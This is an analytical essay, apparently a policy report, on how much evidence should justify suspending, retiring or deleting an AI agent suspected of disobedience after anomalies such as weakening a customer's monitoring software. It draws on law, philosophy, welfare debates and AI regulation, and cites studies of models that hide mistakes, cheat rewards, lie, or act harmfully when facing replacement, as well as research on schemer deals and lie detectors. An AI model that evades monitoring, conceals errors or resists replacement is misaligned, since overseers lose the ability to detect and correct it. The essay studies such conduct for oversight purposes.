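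They propose a version for workplaces, in which the recorder would investigate complaints but have no part in ordinary personnel decisions. He would take no action on a complaint that proved totally unfounded, and would send one that was more likely true than not to a formal hearing. If a complaint was only possibly true, he would store it where nobody else could see it. He would send the stored complaints to a hearing once they together made it more likely than not that at least one incident had occurred, after allowing for the chance that some were not independent.

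A rule could also set the number of complaints that leads to a hearing. A referee for Schauer and Zeckhauser's article ridiculed such rules by imagining one under which a certain number of puffs of smoke must mean fire. Schauer and Zeckhauser reply that a blunt rule may still make fewer mistakes than people using their own judgement. They leave other problems open, including whether the accused should be able to answer a complaint when the recorder files it. They are also wary of giving warnings, since a student who knows the first offence brings only a warning has an incentive to cheat once.

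If the anomalies are independent, a recorder at the company would put the probability at 56 per cent after the third and send the case to a hearing. But the probability passes the 10 per cent threshold for suspension after the second, so the recorder should be able to request a reversible restriction before there is enough evidence for a hearing. The agent must not have access to the file, or it could learn how many anomalies it can cause before facing a restriction or hearing.

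### How a threshold changes behaviour

Kaplan's formula assumes that the set of cases to be decided is fixed. Kaplow objects that people who know the threshold will adjust their behaviour to it. A lower threshold deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones, because people fear being wrongly penalised. For example, doctors may avoid high-risk patients if courts find malpractice too readily, and companies may compete less aggressively if they fear a mistaken antitrust judgment.

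On this view, the best threshold for a penalty depends on how many harmful acts a slightly lower one would deter, how many harmless acts it would discourage, and how much society gains or loses from each. It does not depend on the probability that a particular defendant is guilty. A very low threshold may be right if the harmful acts are disastrous and easy to deter, and few useful acts resemble them. Courts should demand very strong evidence if the harmful acts are minor and hard to deter, and a lower threshold would discourage many useful ones.

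A higher standard of proof can lead to more mistaken penalties. When police start from a crime and look for the culprit, raising the standard weakens deterrence, so people commit more crimes. The police then carry out more investigations, each of which may catch an innocent person. These extra investigations could lead to more mistaken penalties than the higher standard prevents.

Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct differently. An official who grants a driving licence or approves a drug is mainly deciding whether to permit an activity, much as a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. These decisions depend on the harms and benefits as well as the probabilities, as in Kaplan's formula. An examiner should be more certain that a driver is safe before licensing him to carry hazardous substances than before granting an ordinary licence. Many decisions are mixed. For example, taking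 away a drunk driver's licence keeps him off the road and also deters others.

Suspending the agent is mainly a decision about future conduct, so the formula is a reasonable guide. But the company's policy will also affect how people around the agent behave. If one anomaly report suspends the agent for three months, staff who depend on it may stop reporting anomalies. If the developer uses the same incidents in training, the model might learn to avoid whatever led to suspension, including admitting its own mistakes. Brief checks after the first report and longer restrictions after the second would reduce both risks.

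Kaplow admits that the information his method requires is hard to obtain, and he offers no number to replace the legal standards. His analysis is most useful as a reason to ask, before setting a threshold, who will know about it and how they will respond.

### Whether to investigate first

If there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent is disobedient, the company could suspend it immediately for three months, at an expected cost of 8,000 dollars. Suppose the company could instead spend nine days examining backups and access records, which would clear 90 per cent of sound agents and, by mistake, 5 per cent of disobedient ones. Of 100 such agents, 80 are sound and 20 are disobedient. The company would clear 72 sound agents and 1 disobedient one, and suspend the other 27, of which 8 are sound. Suspending those 8 would cost 80,000 dollars and clearing the disobedient one would cost 90,000, an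 average of 1,700 dollars per agent. Investigating would therefore save an average of 6,300 dollars per agent, before accounting for the cost of the investigation and the delay.

The company must also decide whether the agent should keep working during the investigation. If losses build up evenly, nine days cost a tenth as much as three months, so stopping a sound agent costs 1,000 dollars and letting a disobedient one continue costs 9,000. If the chance of disobedience is 20 per cent, the expected cost is 800 dollars if the agent stops and 1,800 if it continues. At 5 per cent, it is 950 dollars if the agent stops and 450 if it continues. The company should therefore let the agent work during the investigation after the first anomaly, but stop it before investigating the second.

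Brooks (2023) argues that a court's preliminary decisions are distinctive because the court will reconsider them later. The court should therefore consider their option value, meaning the value of keeping later choices open, as well as the merits. Suspending an AI agent has high option value because the company can resume or delete it afterwards. Letting the agent run under close observation also has option value, since it may produce evidence that a suspended agent cannot. The company loses that value if the agent does irreversible damage in the meantime.

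Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, considers a similar choice in legal proceedings, where officials must repeatedly decide whether to continue a case or end it. More information is worth having only if it might change the decision. If the evidence against the agent would still meet the threshold for suspension after the most favourable result, there is no reason to wait for that result before suspending it. The result might still affect the decision to delete the agent, and waiting at that stage does very little harm because the agent is already idle.

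Delay is most dangerous when harm comes suddenly or evidence disappears. An agent that can delete the software and its backups with a few commands could do all its damage on the first of the nine days. If the servers overwrite their logs every week, the company should copy the logs immediately, before it decides whether it suspects anything.

### Suspending a doctor

In British medical regulation, an Interim Orders Tribunal can suspend doctors, or impose conditions on their work, while an investigation continues. It may act to protect the public, otherwise in the public interest, or in the doctor's own interests. The tribunal "does not make findings of fact", according to guidance quoted in the National Archives' *Sheela Jogula Ramaswamy v General Medical Council*.

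Blake Morgan's *Challenging interim orders* explains that the tribunal instead asks whether the doctor's fitness to practise may be impaired in a way that poses a risk. In a 2013 case summarised in the New Law Journal's *Medical practitioner* (2013), a court called this an assessment of risk, but added that the tribunal may still need a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would support the allegation if nobody answered it. Panels that regulate nurses ask a similar question. The Nursing and Midwifery Council's *Decision making factors for interim orders* describes it as the risk of letting someone "keep practising without restriction".

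Regular review makes up for the low standard. The tribunal must review an order within six months, and the order lasts at most 18 months unless the High Court extends it. In Dr Ramaswamy's case, the tribunal imposed conditions, including that she tell any new employer about them. It reviewed and maintained the order in March and August 2022, and the High Court heard her request to revoke it that December, three months before it was due to expire. The company could set an expiry date for the agent's suspension, so that somebody has to justify continuing it.

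### Dismissing an employee

British employers may dismiss someone for misconduct without proving that it happened. In *British Home Stores Ltd v Burchell* (1978), a shop had dismissed Miss Burchell for suspected dishonesty, and an industrial tribunal had found this unfair. The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed. According to Personnel Today, it thought that demanding more investigation was illogical when the employer had already formed a reasonable belief after a reasonable inquiry.

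The case gave its name to a three-part test. The employer must genuinely believe that the employee is guilty, have reasonable grounds for the belief, and have investigated as much as was reasonable. Dismissal must also fall within the range of responses open to a reasonable employer, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Inchcape Retail Ltd v Whiting* sets out. The employer decides whether to dismiss, and if the employee complains, an employment tribunal judges whether the employer acted reasonably. The tribunal need not agree that the employee was guilty.

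When a tribunal applies the *Burchell* test, the employer must show its reason for the dismissal, but neither side bears the burden of proving that the grounds and the investigation were reasonable. Many summaries of the test also say, wrongly, that the employer must prove all three parts. Parliament changed the relevant rule in 1980, and in *British Telecommunications PLC v Daniels* the Employment Appeal Tribunal criticises people who still repeat the old one.

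Courts and tribunals can disagree about how much investigation is reasonable. London City Airport dismissed a worker after concluding that he had taken goods from a departure-lounge shop without intending to pay. An employment tribunal found the dismissal fair. The appeal tribunal called that finding perverse because the airport should have interviewed more witnesses and watched the camera footage, which might have cleared him. The Court of Appeal then ruled for the airport, according to Employment Cases Update's *Stuart v London City Airport Ltd* (2013).

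The test sets no minimum probability, and the investigation matters much more than it does in Kaplan's formula. If the company treated its agent like an employee, it might be 86 per cent sure and still fail the test because nobody had checked the clean-up script, or be 56 per cent sure and pass because staff had examined every record they could reasonably obtain. A weakness of the test is that a careful employer can pass it and still be wrong, so it protects the employee from arbitrary treatment better than from error.

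### Withdrawing a security clearance

American officials deciding who may see classified information start with the opposite presumption from a criminal court. Access must be clearly consistent with national security, and Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (2017) requires officials to resolve any doubt against the individual. Under the directive, they may also refuse or withdraw a clearance because of a recent or recurring pattern of questionable judgement, even if no single concern is enough.

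The government agency decides whether to grant a security clearance. Under a 1995 executive order, a person who is refused one receives written reasons, can reply, and can appeal to a panel within the agency. Outside review is very limited. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance, partly because of his criminal convictions. The Supreme Court held that the board that normally reviews dismissals of federal employees could not reassess the denial. The Court described a clearance decision as an attempt to predict behaviour, not a judgement of character, and wrote that such decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials".

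A rule that counts any doubt against the holder of a security clearance suits cases in which one missed threat could be disastrous. By that standard, the company should already have withdrawn its agent's access to the monitoring software. But officials have little reason to weigh false alarms properly, because they may be blamed for years if they miss a spy, while most of the harm from a false alarm falls on the person who loses the clearance, and no outside body corrects the mistake.

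### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the model keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157.

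China grounded the model the next day, and the European regulator followed on 12 March. The same day, the FAA said its review had found no systemic performance problems and no basis for a grounding. It grounded the model on 13 March, after new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage showed similarities between the two flights. American law lets the FAA act immediately when it considers that an emergency affects the safety of air commerce. In its order, the FAA said only that "the possibility of a shared cause" for the two crashes needed investigation.

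Regulators disagreed mainly about what to do when the evidence was incomplete. The FAA wanted data connecting the crashes before it acted, while the Chinese and European authorities did not wait for it. A grounding is expensive, and two accidents close together can be a coincidence. But if the aircraft model was faulty, each further day of flying as regulators waited for certainty risked hundreds of lives.

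The grounding order had no expiry date. The FAA lifted it on 18 November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned the flight-control software and the public had commented on the changes the agency proposed to require. The FAA had grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, then took 20 months to establish that they could fly again.

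## Does a trusted AI system deserve the benefit of the doubt?

The company has already counted its agent's clean record as evidence by lowering its initial suspicion from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Giving the agent the benefit of the doubt would mean favouring it beyond that, for example by demanding more proof before a suspension than the financial costs justify. People often think a trusted colleague deserves such treatment, which may be out of loyalty, because a wrongful suspension would harm the colleague, or because harsh treatment would teach everyone else to hide their errors.

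### Trust and resistance to evidence

When a woman hears that a close friend has treated someone cruelly, she may look for innocent explanations where a stranger would believe the story. The philosophers Judith Baker (1987), Simon Keller (2004) and Sarah Stroud (2006) argued that friendship can require resisting evidence in this way. In Stroud's view, a good friend defends her friend in public and also sincerely believes a kinder account than the evidence supports, so the demands of friendship conflict with the usual rules for forming beliefs.

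Faulkner argues in *Giving the Benefit of the Doubt* that a person can come to know that a friend is innocent by believing her when she says so. He mentions Peter Hyman, who, despite the evidence, believed O. J. Simpson when he denied killing his former wife. A criminal jury acquitted Simpson in 1995, and a civil jury found him liable in 1997. Such a denial is hard to rely on because a guilty man would probably have said the same thing.

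Critics regard this resistance as a fault in reasoning. In *Resistance to evidence and the duty to believe*, Simion describes it as a malfunction in which someone fails to take in facts that she is in a position to know and that make a claim more probable. The effect can be large when there are several signs. If each of the agent's four anomalies is five times as likely from a disobedient agent as from a sound one, a manager who is fond of the agent might treat each as only twice as likely, and so put the probability of disobedience at 14 per cent instead of 86. Each allowance seems small, but together they reduce the weight of the evidence by a factor of 39.

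A third view is that loyalty should affect conduct but not belief. Soter takes a middle position of this kind, in which friendship gives people reasons, but not reasons for belief. A loyal friend can ask for the other side of a story and check the story before repeating it, without changing her estimate of whether it is true. The company can similarly examine the clean-up script before it complains to the agent's supplier. Staff can look hard for innocent explanations without being biased, as long as they look equally hard for guilty ones and report what they find.

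It is doubtful that anyone can owe loyalty to a program. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by noting that a person you trust can betray you, while an alarm clock that breaks can only disappoint you. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others without letting them prove themselves may rely on them but do not trust them. Not every philosopher accepts this view, but if it is right, the company has relied on its agent for 18 months without trusting it, because software monitored the agent throughout.

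Even if an AI system could be someone's friend, friendship would be a poor reason for a manager to favour it at work. Someone who thinks too highly of a friend often bears much of the risk personally, but a manager's misplaced trust in an AI system puts customers at risk. Courts keep judges off their friends' cases for a similar reason.

Staff may become attached to an AI system and not see their leniency as a bias. Anthropic reports that many people inside and outside the company were fond of Claude Opus 3. *Morality Justifies Motivated Reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo) found in three studies that people treat moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence does not support, such as that a friend is innocent. Telling reviewers to be objective may therefore achieve little if they think loyalty is the right response. Hawley (2014) gives them more useful guidance in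 *Partiality and prejudice in trusting*, arguing that one can reasonably trust different friends to different degrees and in different matters. Similarly, an agent may deserve confidence when it installs updates and much less when it describes its own work.

### Moral encroachment

Some philosophers think that the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence it needs. Defenders of this view, called moral encroachment, often start from cases of racial profiling. In one, a waiter has statistics suggesting that Black diners usually tip badly, and he concludes that a particular Black family will too. Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, argues that a belief can need stronger evidence when the moral stakes are higher, so one like the waiter's can lack justification even if equally strong statistics would justify a harmless belief. *Moral Encroachment and Moral Reasons For and Against Withheld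 Belief* describes a version under which someone who might harm a person by believing something false about them should suspend judgement and look for more evidence.

Critics reply that only evidence can justify a belief, and that the moral stakes determine what one should do or say. *Regrettable beliefs* (2020) argues that the two leading accounts, Basu's and Mark Schroeder's, cannot easily explain how a belief that nobody acts on or mentions can affect the person it is about. There is also a problem of symmetry, because if believing something can wrong a person, so can failing to believe it. The employee who accused the Vermont police officer of harassment had a stake in the outcome too. If her stake lowers the evidence required while his raises it, the theory needs some way to balance them, and it may sometimes require people to believe against the evidence.

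The company can avoid most of this dispute because it can restrict the agent without forming a belief about whether the agent is disobedient. Moral encroachment would matter mainly if the company announced that the agent was disobedient. Even then, moral encroachment would protect the agent for its own sake only if people can wrong the agent.

### Does the agent have interests?

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Long, Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a "realistic, non-negligible chance" that some AI systems will be moral patients in the near future. It recommends that developers examine their systems for signs of consciousness and robust agency, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate moral concern. The argument depends only on the chance being large enough to deserve some weight, as a small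 chance of fire is enough reason to install an alarm. A reader can accept it without believing that today's models have feelings.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) doubt that anyone can base workable rules on the chance that an AI system is a moral patient. Some philosophers hold that a moral patient needs only consciousness, others that it must also be able to feel pleasure or pain, and others that having goals is enough. Scientists also disagree about what consciousness requires. If it depends on how information flows through a mind, an AI system might have it, but theories that require a living brain or a body probably exclude current models. Some theorists think consciousness is an illusion.

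A commenter on an article by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a blunter objection, that current models are a "stateless bag of floating point numbers" that people copy and end constantly. The commenter replies that some people with severe amnesia are in a similar position, and that some models now have a form of memory. The exchange does not settle what would count as harming a model. If ending one copy harms nobody, a company that suspends its own agent probably harms nobody either, but deleting the weights ends every possible copy.

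The theories also disagree about particular measures. If only pleasure and pain matter, suspension may not harm a model at all, because a stored model feels nothing. If goals matter, suspension prevents the model from pursuing them, and retraining might be worse because it replaces them.

One could include possible harm to the AI agent in the cost of a false alarm. In the earlier example, a false alarm cost 10,000 dollars and a miss 90,000, which put the threshold for suspension at 10 per cent. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that suspension harms the agent in a way that matters morally. If we value that harm at 100,000 dollars, the expected cost of a false alarm rises by 1,000 dollars and the threshold rises only to 10.9 per cent. If we value it at 10 million, the threshold becomes 55 per cent. Nobody has a good method for choosing between these values, so we cannot at present use the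 interests of AI systems to justify any particular threshold. Those interests are a better reason to choose the gentler of two measures that protect people equally well.

### Keeping the weights

Preserving a retired model's weights is one such measure. Anthropic has promised to do this for models it has released publicly and for those in significant internal use. Its reasons included the value of old models to users and researchers, and the possibility that the models have morally relevant preferences. It also cited safety, because some Claude models in fictional tests took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other means of objecting. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promise for going beyond anything he had seen at other developers, but wanted more done to keep old models accessible.

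Anthropic also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users who had grown attached to particular models. After Claude Opus 3 retired, Anthropic kept it available to paying users and gave it a place to publish essays, as it had requested. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

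A developer can be less sure that a model is disobedient before withdrawing it if the weights are kept. For example, if withdrawing a disobedient model would prevent 100,000 dollars of harm and permanently losing a sound one would cost 900,000 dollars, the developer should be more than 90 per cent sure that the model is disobedient before deleting it. Retiring the model and keeping its weights prevents nearly the same harm. If a mistaken retirement is certain to be discovered and reversed, and the interruption costs 20,000 dollars, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. If the chance of discovery and reversal is only 80 per cent, the expected cost of a mistaken retirement is 196,000 dollars and the threshold is about 66 per cent.

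If nobody ever reopens the case, retiring a sound model is as bad as deleting it, except that the stored weights may be useful for research. So a developer that wants to act on weaker evidence because it has kept the weights also needs to set a date for reviewing the decision. Storing the weights carries some risk too, since somebody could steal them or restart the model.

The company would also need more than the weights to restore its agent. The agent has kept notes for 18 months, and its behaviour depends on those notes, its instructions and its tools. The company should copy all of these when it suspends the agent. Otherwise it might later be unable to reproduce what happened, even with the same model.

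### Punishment and disclosure

An agent has a reason to hide a mistake if it expects the same suspension whether it admits the mistake or someone else discovers it. Suppose that every known mistake leads to a 13-week suspension. An agent that wants to keep working loses 13 weeks if it admits a mistake, but an average of 3.9 weeks if it hides the mistake and has a 30 per cent chance of being discovered. If the company instead responds to an admitted mistake with a one-week check, the agent does better by admitting it whenever the chance of discovery is above 1 in 13, or about 8 per cent. Leniency therefore works only if the company also has a reasonable chance of discovering mistakes itself.

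Salib and Goldstein make a related argument about future AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have goals that conflict with human ones. Threatening such a system with further penalties would hardly deter it, because it would already expect its owner to switch it off or reprogram it.

They doubt, however, that a promise not to delete such systems would be enough to prevent conflict. In their model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Each side gets 3,000 units of value if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000, and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack.

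A right against deletion can change this result. Suppose that, with this right, an AI that obeys while humans exploit its work gets 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 from a fight, so it prefers to obey. The humans would get only 3,000 by leaving the AI alone, so they prefer to exploit it. But if a lone attacker could gain only 3,999 at the start, no version of the right works. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave the humans with less than 3,000, so they would prefer to leave it alone. The AI would then gain by attacking.

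The promise also has to be believable. Humans may later withdraw a right that burdens them, and an AI could expect that. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, since trade can benefit both sides. They acknowledge that their results depend on the payoffs they assume. Their model poorly describes an agent that forgets its instructions during long tasks, but it is a reason to doubt that preserving weights would by itself persuade a strategic system to reveal anything.

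Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying a misaligned AI for disclosure. The developer would offer a donation to a foundation that represents the AI's interests, and release the money once people could verify that the AI had helped, for example by demonstrating how it deceives them. The AI might not believe the offer, and one powerful enough to seize control might ignore it. A harmless model might also accept for no particular reason, so payment would depend on whether the AI was scheming. A comment on the proposal suggests paying something for an admission of scheming and more for compelling evidence.

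*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete soon, because such deals do not depend on long-term promises. The company could do this by promising to review, within a week, any mistake the agent reports, and by keeping that promise.

An agent could exploit this leniency. If it never loses more than a week's work by confessing, it could break a rule whenever it would gain more than that, and then confess. The company can reduce this incentive by reversing whatever the agent gained, responding more strongly to repeated violations, and being lenient only when the agent comes forward before anyone asks. It cannot remove the problem entirely. If the agent admits that it weakened the monitoring on purpose, the company must take away its access to the monitoring software. Even if the company regards this as a precaution, it gives the agent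 the same reason to stay silent as a punishment would.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method meant to separate admission from punishment. The model first answers a request, then writes a confession about whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer.

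One test asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put an incorrect word count after each sentence, then wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That appears to be a share of all responses. If so, and if half of them broke the instructions, about 9 per cent of the violations went unconfessed.

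Four OpenAI researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare the method to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep the proceeds of the wrongdoing. This fits the objection to leniency, and OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. In one experiment with a reward that was easy to cheat, the model cheated more as training went on, but its confessions became more accurate. That can suit a developer, who can correct faults it knows about. It suits a company less if its agent has access to live systems, because a confession may come after the damage. OpenAI also describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept, and most of the missed confessions came from confusion rather than concealment.

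### The agent's own explanation

Fair procedures usually let the accused answer the accusation. Asking the agent takes almost no effort, and its answer may lead staff to records they had not thought to check. But the agent may not know why it acted as it did, and it may not be honest.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) illustrates the first problem. It tested whether six language models could tell which answer a teenager had written, and examined how they explained their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, using words such as "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions, but it was also the model most influenced by the bias it described. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a report of how the model reached its judgement.

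Models are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared what models said they would do with what they did in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. When models predicted from a general description of the situation, the correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. It was 0.19 when they could read records of their own past behaviour, but a different model that read the same records scored 0.28. Models also understated harmful behaviour when asked about themselves instead of AI agents in general.

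Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions, and an agent might do better at explaining what it has already done. But if it has no memory of the job in which the log disappeared, it can only reconstruct events from records, as an outsider would. The company could therefore ask another model to explain the same records and compare the two accounts.

Lie detectors can't yet settle whether the agent is honest. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving tested four of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that examine a model's internal activity or the probabilities of its words had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on models told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie.

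A fourth detector, which reads the model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose written reasoning revealed their hidden beliefs. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other evidence.

A detector that is right 65 per cent of the time on both lies and honest answers gives a likelihood ratio of 65/35, or about 1.9. If it flags the agent's denial as a lie, a 20 per cent suspicion rises only to about 32 per cent, and even this assumes the detector works as well on the agent as it did in the study.

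Developers usually see only a model's behaviour, so they cannot simply train it to say what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) suggests an approach, using the example of a football referee. If someone checks every decision against an infallible video after the match and rewards the correct ones, the referee does best by saying what he thinks most likely happened. Similarly, a developer could reward a model for accounts that turn out to be true. The method depends on the later check, so it helps least with questions nobody can answer, such as why a log disappeared when no backup exists.

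The company should therefore ask the agent for details that staff can check, since a bare denial provides almost no evidence. If the agent says the clean-up script deleted the log at two in the morning, staff can compare that with the script's records. They should ask about ordinary jobs as well as suspicious ones. They should not suggest an answer, because models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a questioner pushes back. For the same reason, an admission also needs support from the records.

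### Independent review

Someone with no stake in the outcome should then judge the agent's explanation. The supplier has a commercial interest in clearing its model, the staff who use the agent want it back, and the security team may fear blame for missing a real threat. A reviewer from outside these groups could ask one person to argue for the innocent explanations and another to argue for disobedience, giving both the same records. The reviewer also needs the power to lift a restriction, because otherwise the agent's explanation can make no difference.

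## What thresholds have been set or proposed for AI systems?

The company can set its own standard of proof for restricting its agent. The agent's supplier and the developer of the underlying model also have to follow laws and published policies, which mostly use phrases such as "reason to suspect" instead of probabilities. Some of these rules base the decision to act on whether a system has caused harm or broken a rule, others on what it would be able to do, and a few on whether its developer has shown it to be safe.

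### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments published in July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, delay the obligations for many high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those that help decide whom to hire and those that serve as safety parts of products such as medical devices. The amendments also give more power to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

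Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if somebody died, and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure.

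After a death, the provider must report "as soon as it suspects" that its system was the cause, which requires less evidence than a reasonable likelihood. It may send an incomplete report and complete it later. The Commission's draft guidance also counts indirect causes, such as an incorrect medical analysis, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

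The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A developer therefore could not quietly retrain a suspect model and replace the weights that investigators need.

The reporting duty in Article 73 is partly meant to detect risks early, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template serious AI incidents*. But the duty begins only after harm has occurred. The agent's four anomalies have harmed nobody, so they would not be reportable even if the agent were a high-risk system. Article 73 deals with known harm whose cause is uncertain, while the company does not know whether the odd behaviour it has seen will lead to harm.

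The reporting duty in Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The rules that classify systems as high-risk start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then the duty seems to have little practical effect.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, national authorities can act before any harm occurs. If an authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that an AI system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it finds that the system does not comply, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the operator fails to do so, the authority can restrict or ban the system. Other national authorities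 and the European Commission then normally have three months to object.

This procedure also dates from 2 August 2026, but it cannot enforce requirements that do not yet apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists prohibited uses, transparency, AI literacy and general-purpose models as the areas where enforcement began that day. The procedure also fits the company's agent poorly, because a threat to a firm's software may not endanger anyone's health, safety or rights, and an agent with a bad disposition might still comply with every applicable rule. The Act covers part of this gap by letting authorities require measures against a high-risk system that complies with the law but is still dangerous.

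### Suspicion, investigation and recall

The amended Act has a separate procedure for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office may open an investigation if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance", according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It can request information before opening one, and can order an operator to keep data and documents. These powers help secure evidence, as copying the agent's logs at once does.

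A formal decision that an operator has broken the law requires extra steps. The AI Office must send the operator its preliminary findings and let it see the case file, subject to limits on confidential material. It must then publish the decision with the operator's name. The Act does not state how certain the Office must be when it "finds" a breach, but the extra steps suit a public finding.

For general-purpose models, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires that the panel have "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The panel must give the facts and its reasons, and at least a simple majority of its members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). An alert does not restrict the model, but it can lead the AI Office to test it,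 and the Office may then ask for access to the model, including its source code.

The European Commission's *Article 93* then allows the Commission to request mitigation measures from the developer of such a model if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The Commission may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the requirement of serious concern applies only to mitigation. A recall request need only be "necessary and appropriate", a standard that applies to every measure the article lists.

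A recall is probably rarely "necessary and appropriate" without strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. Read literally, though, the rules let the Commission demand a recall on weaker evidence than it needs to demand a new safeguard. This may be deliberate, since a developer that refuses to comply with its legal duties could then face a recall whether or not its model is dangerous. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Before it does, the AI Office may negotiate with the developer, and the Commission may accept binding commitments instead.

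### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most capable models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Unlike Article 73, the California law covers one kind of misaligned behaviour that has not yet harmed anyone. Developers must report a model that uses deception against them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

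The agent's change to the monitoring software is a little like this but would probably not qualify, because it altered a customer's monitoring rather than the developer's, nobody has established deception, and the threat is to one company's software. The case for a report would be much stronger if the developer's own copy of the model made the same change while working on the developer's systems.

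The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, starting when they learned of the incident or learned facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law but kept the 72-hour deadline.

When the evidence is ambiguous, it matters whether the period starts when a developer discovers an incident or when it has facts that support a reasonable belief. Suppose a developer thinks it 60 per cent likely that its model disabled a monitor on purpose. If the test is discovery, the developer could argue that it has not yet discovered an incident, and keep investigating. If the test is reasonable belief, the period has probably already begun. This second test depends on the facts the developer has, so the developer can't gain time by declining to draw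 a conclusion from them.

### What developers' own frameworks measure

Developers publish frameworks that describe when they will add safeguards or hold back a model. These frameworks mostly concern what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, has three tiers for loss of control. A model in the middle tier can do roughly the work of a human expert and can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. In the top tier, monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI says these tiers are exploratory and may change substantially, except for the parts about AI improving itself.

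The tiers depend on a model's capabilities, not on whether it has ever evaded anyone. Two equally capable models belong in the same tier even if one has caused four anomalies and the other none.

OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold for dangerous capability when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. It also regards a single measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum estimate, since better tools or instructions might reveal more. If residual risk is unacceptable, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

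OpenAI's framework describes a procedure for handling odd behaviour. OpenAI may learn of possible incidents through automated monitoring or from employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff assess whether an event qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it is, and response teams look for the root cause and contain the incident if necessary. The framework does not state how probable misalignment must be before OpenAI restricts a model, or whether several minor events should be considered together.

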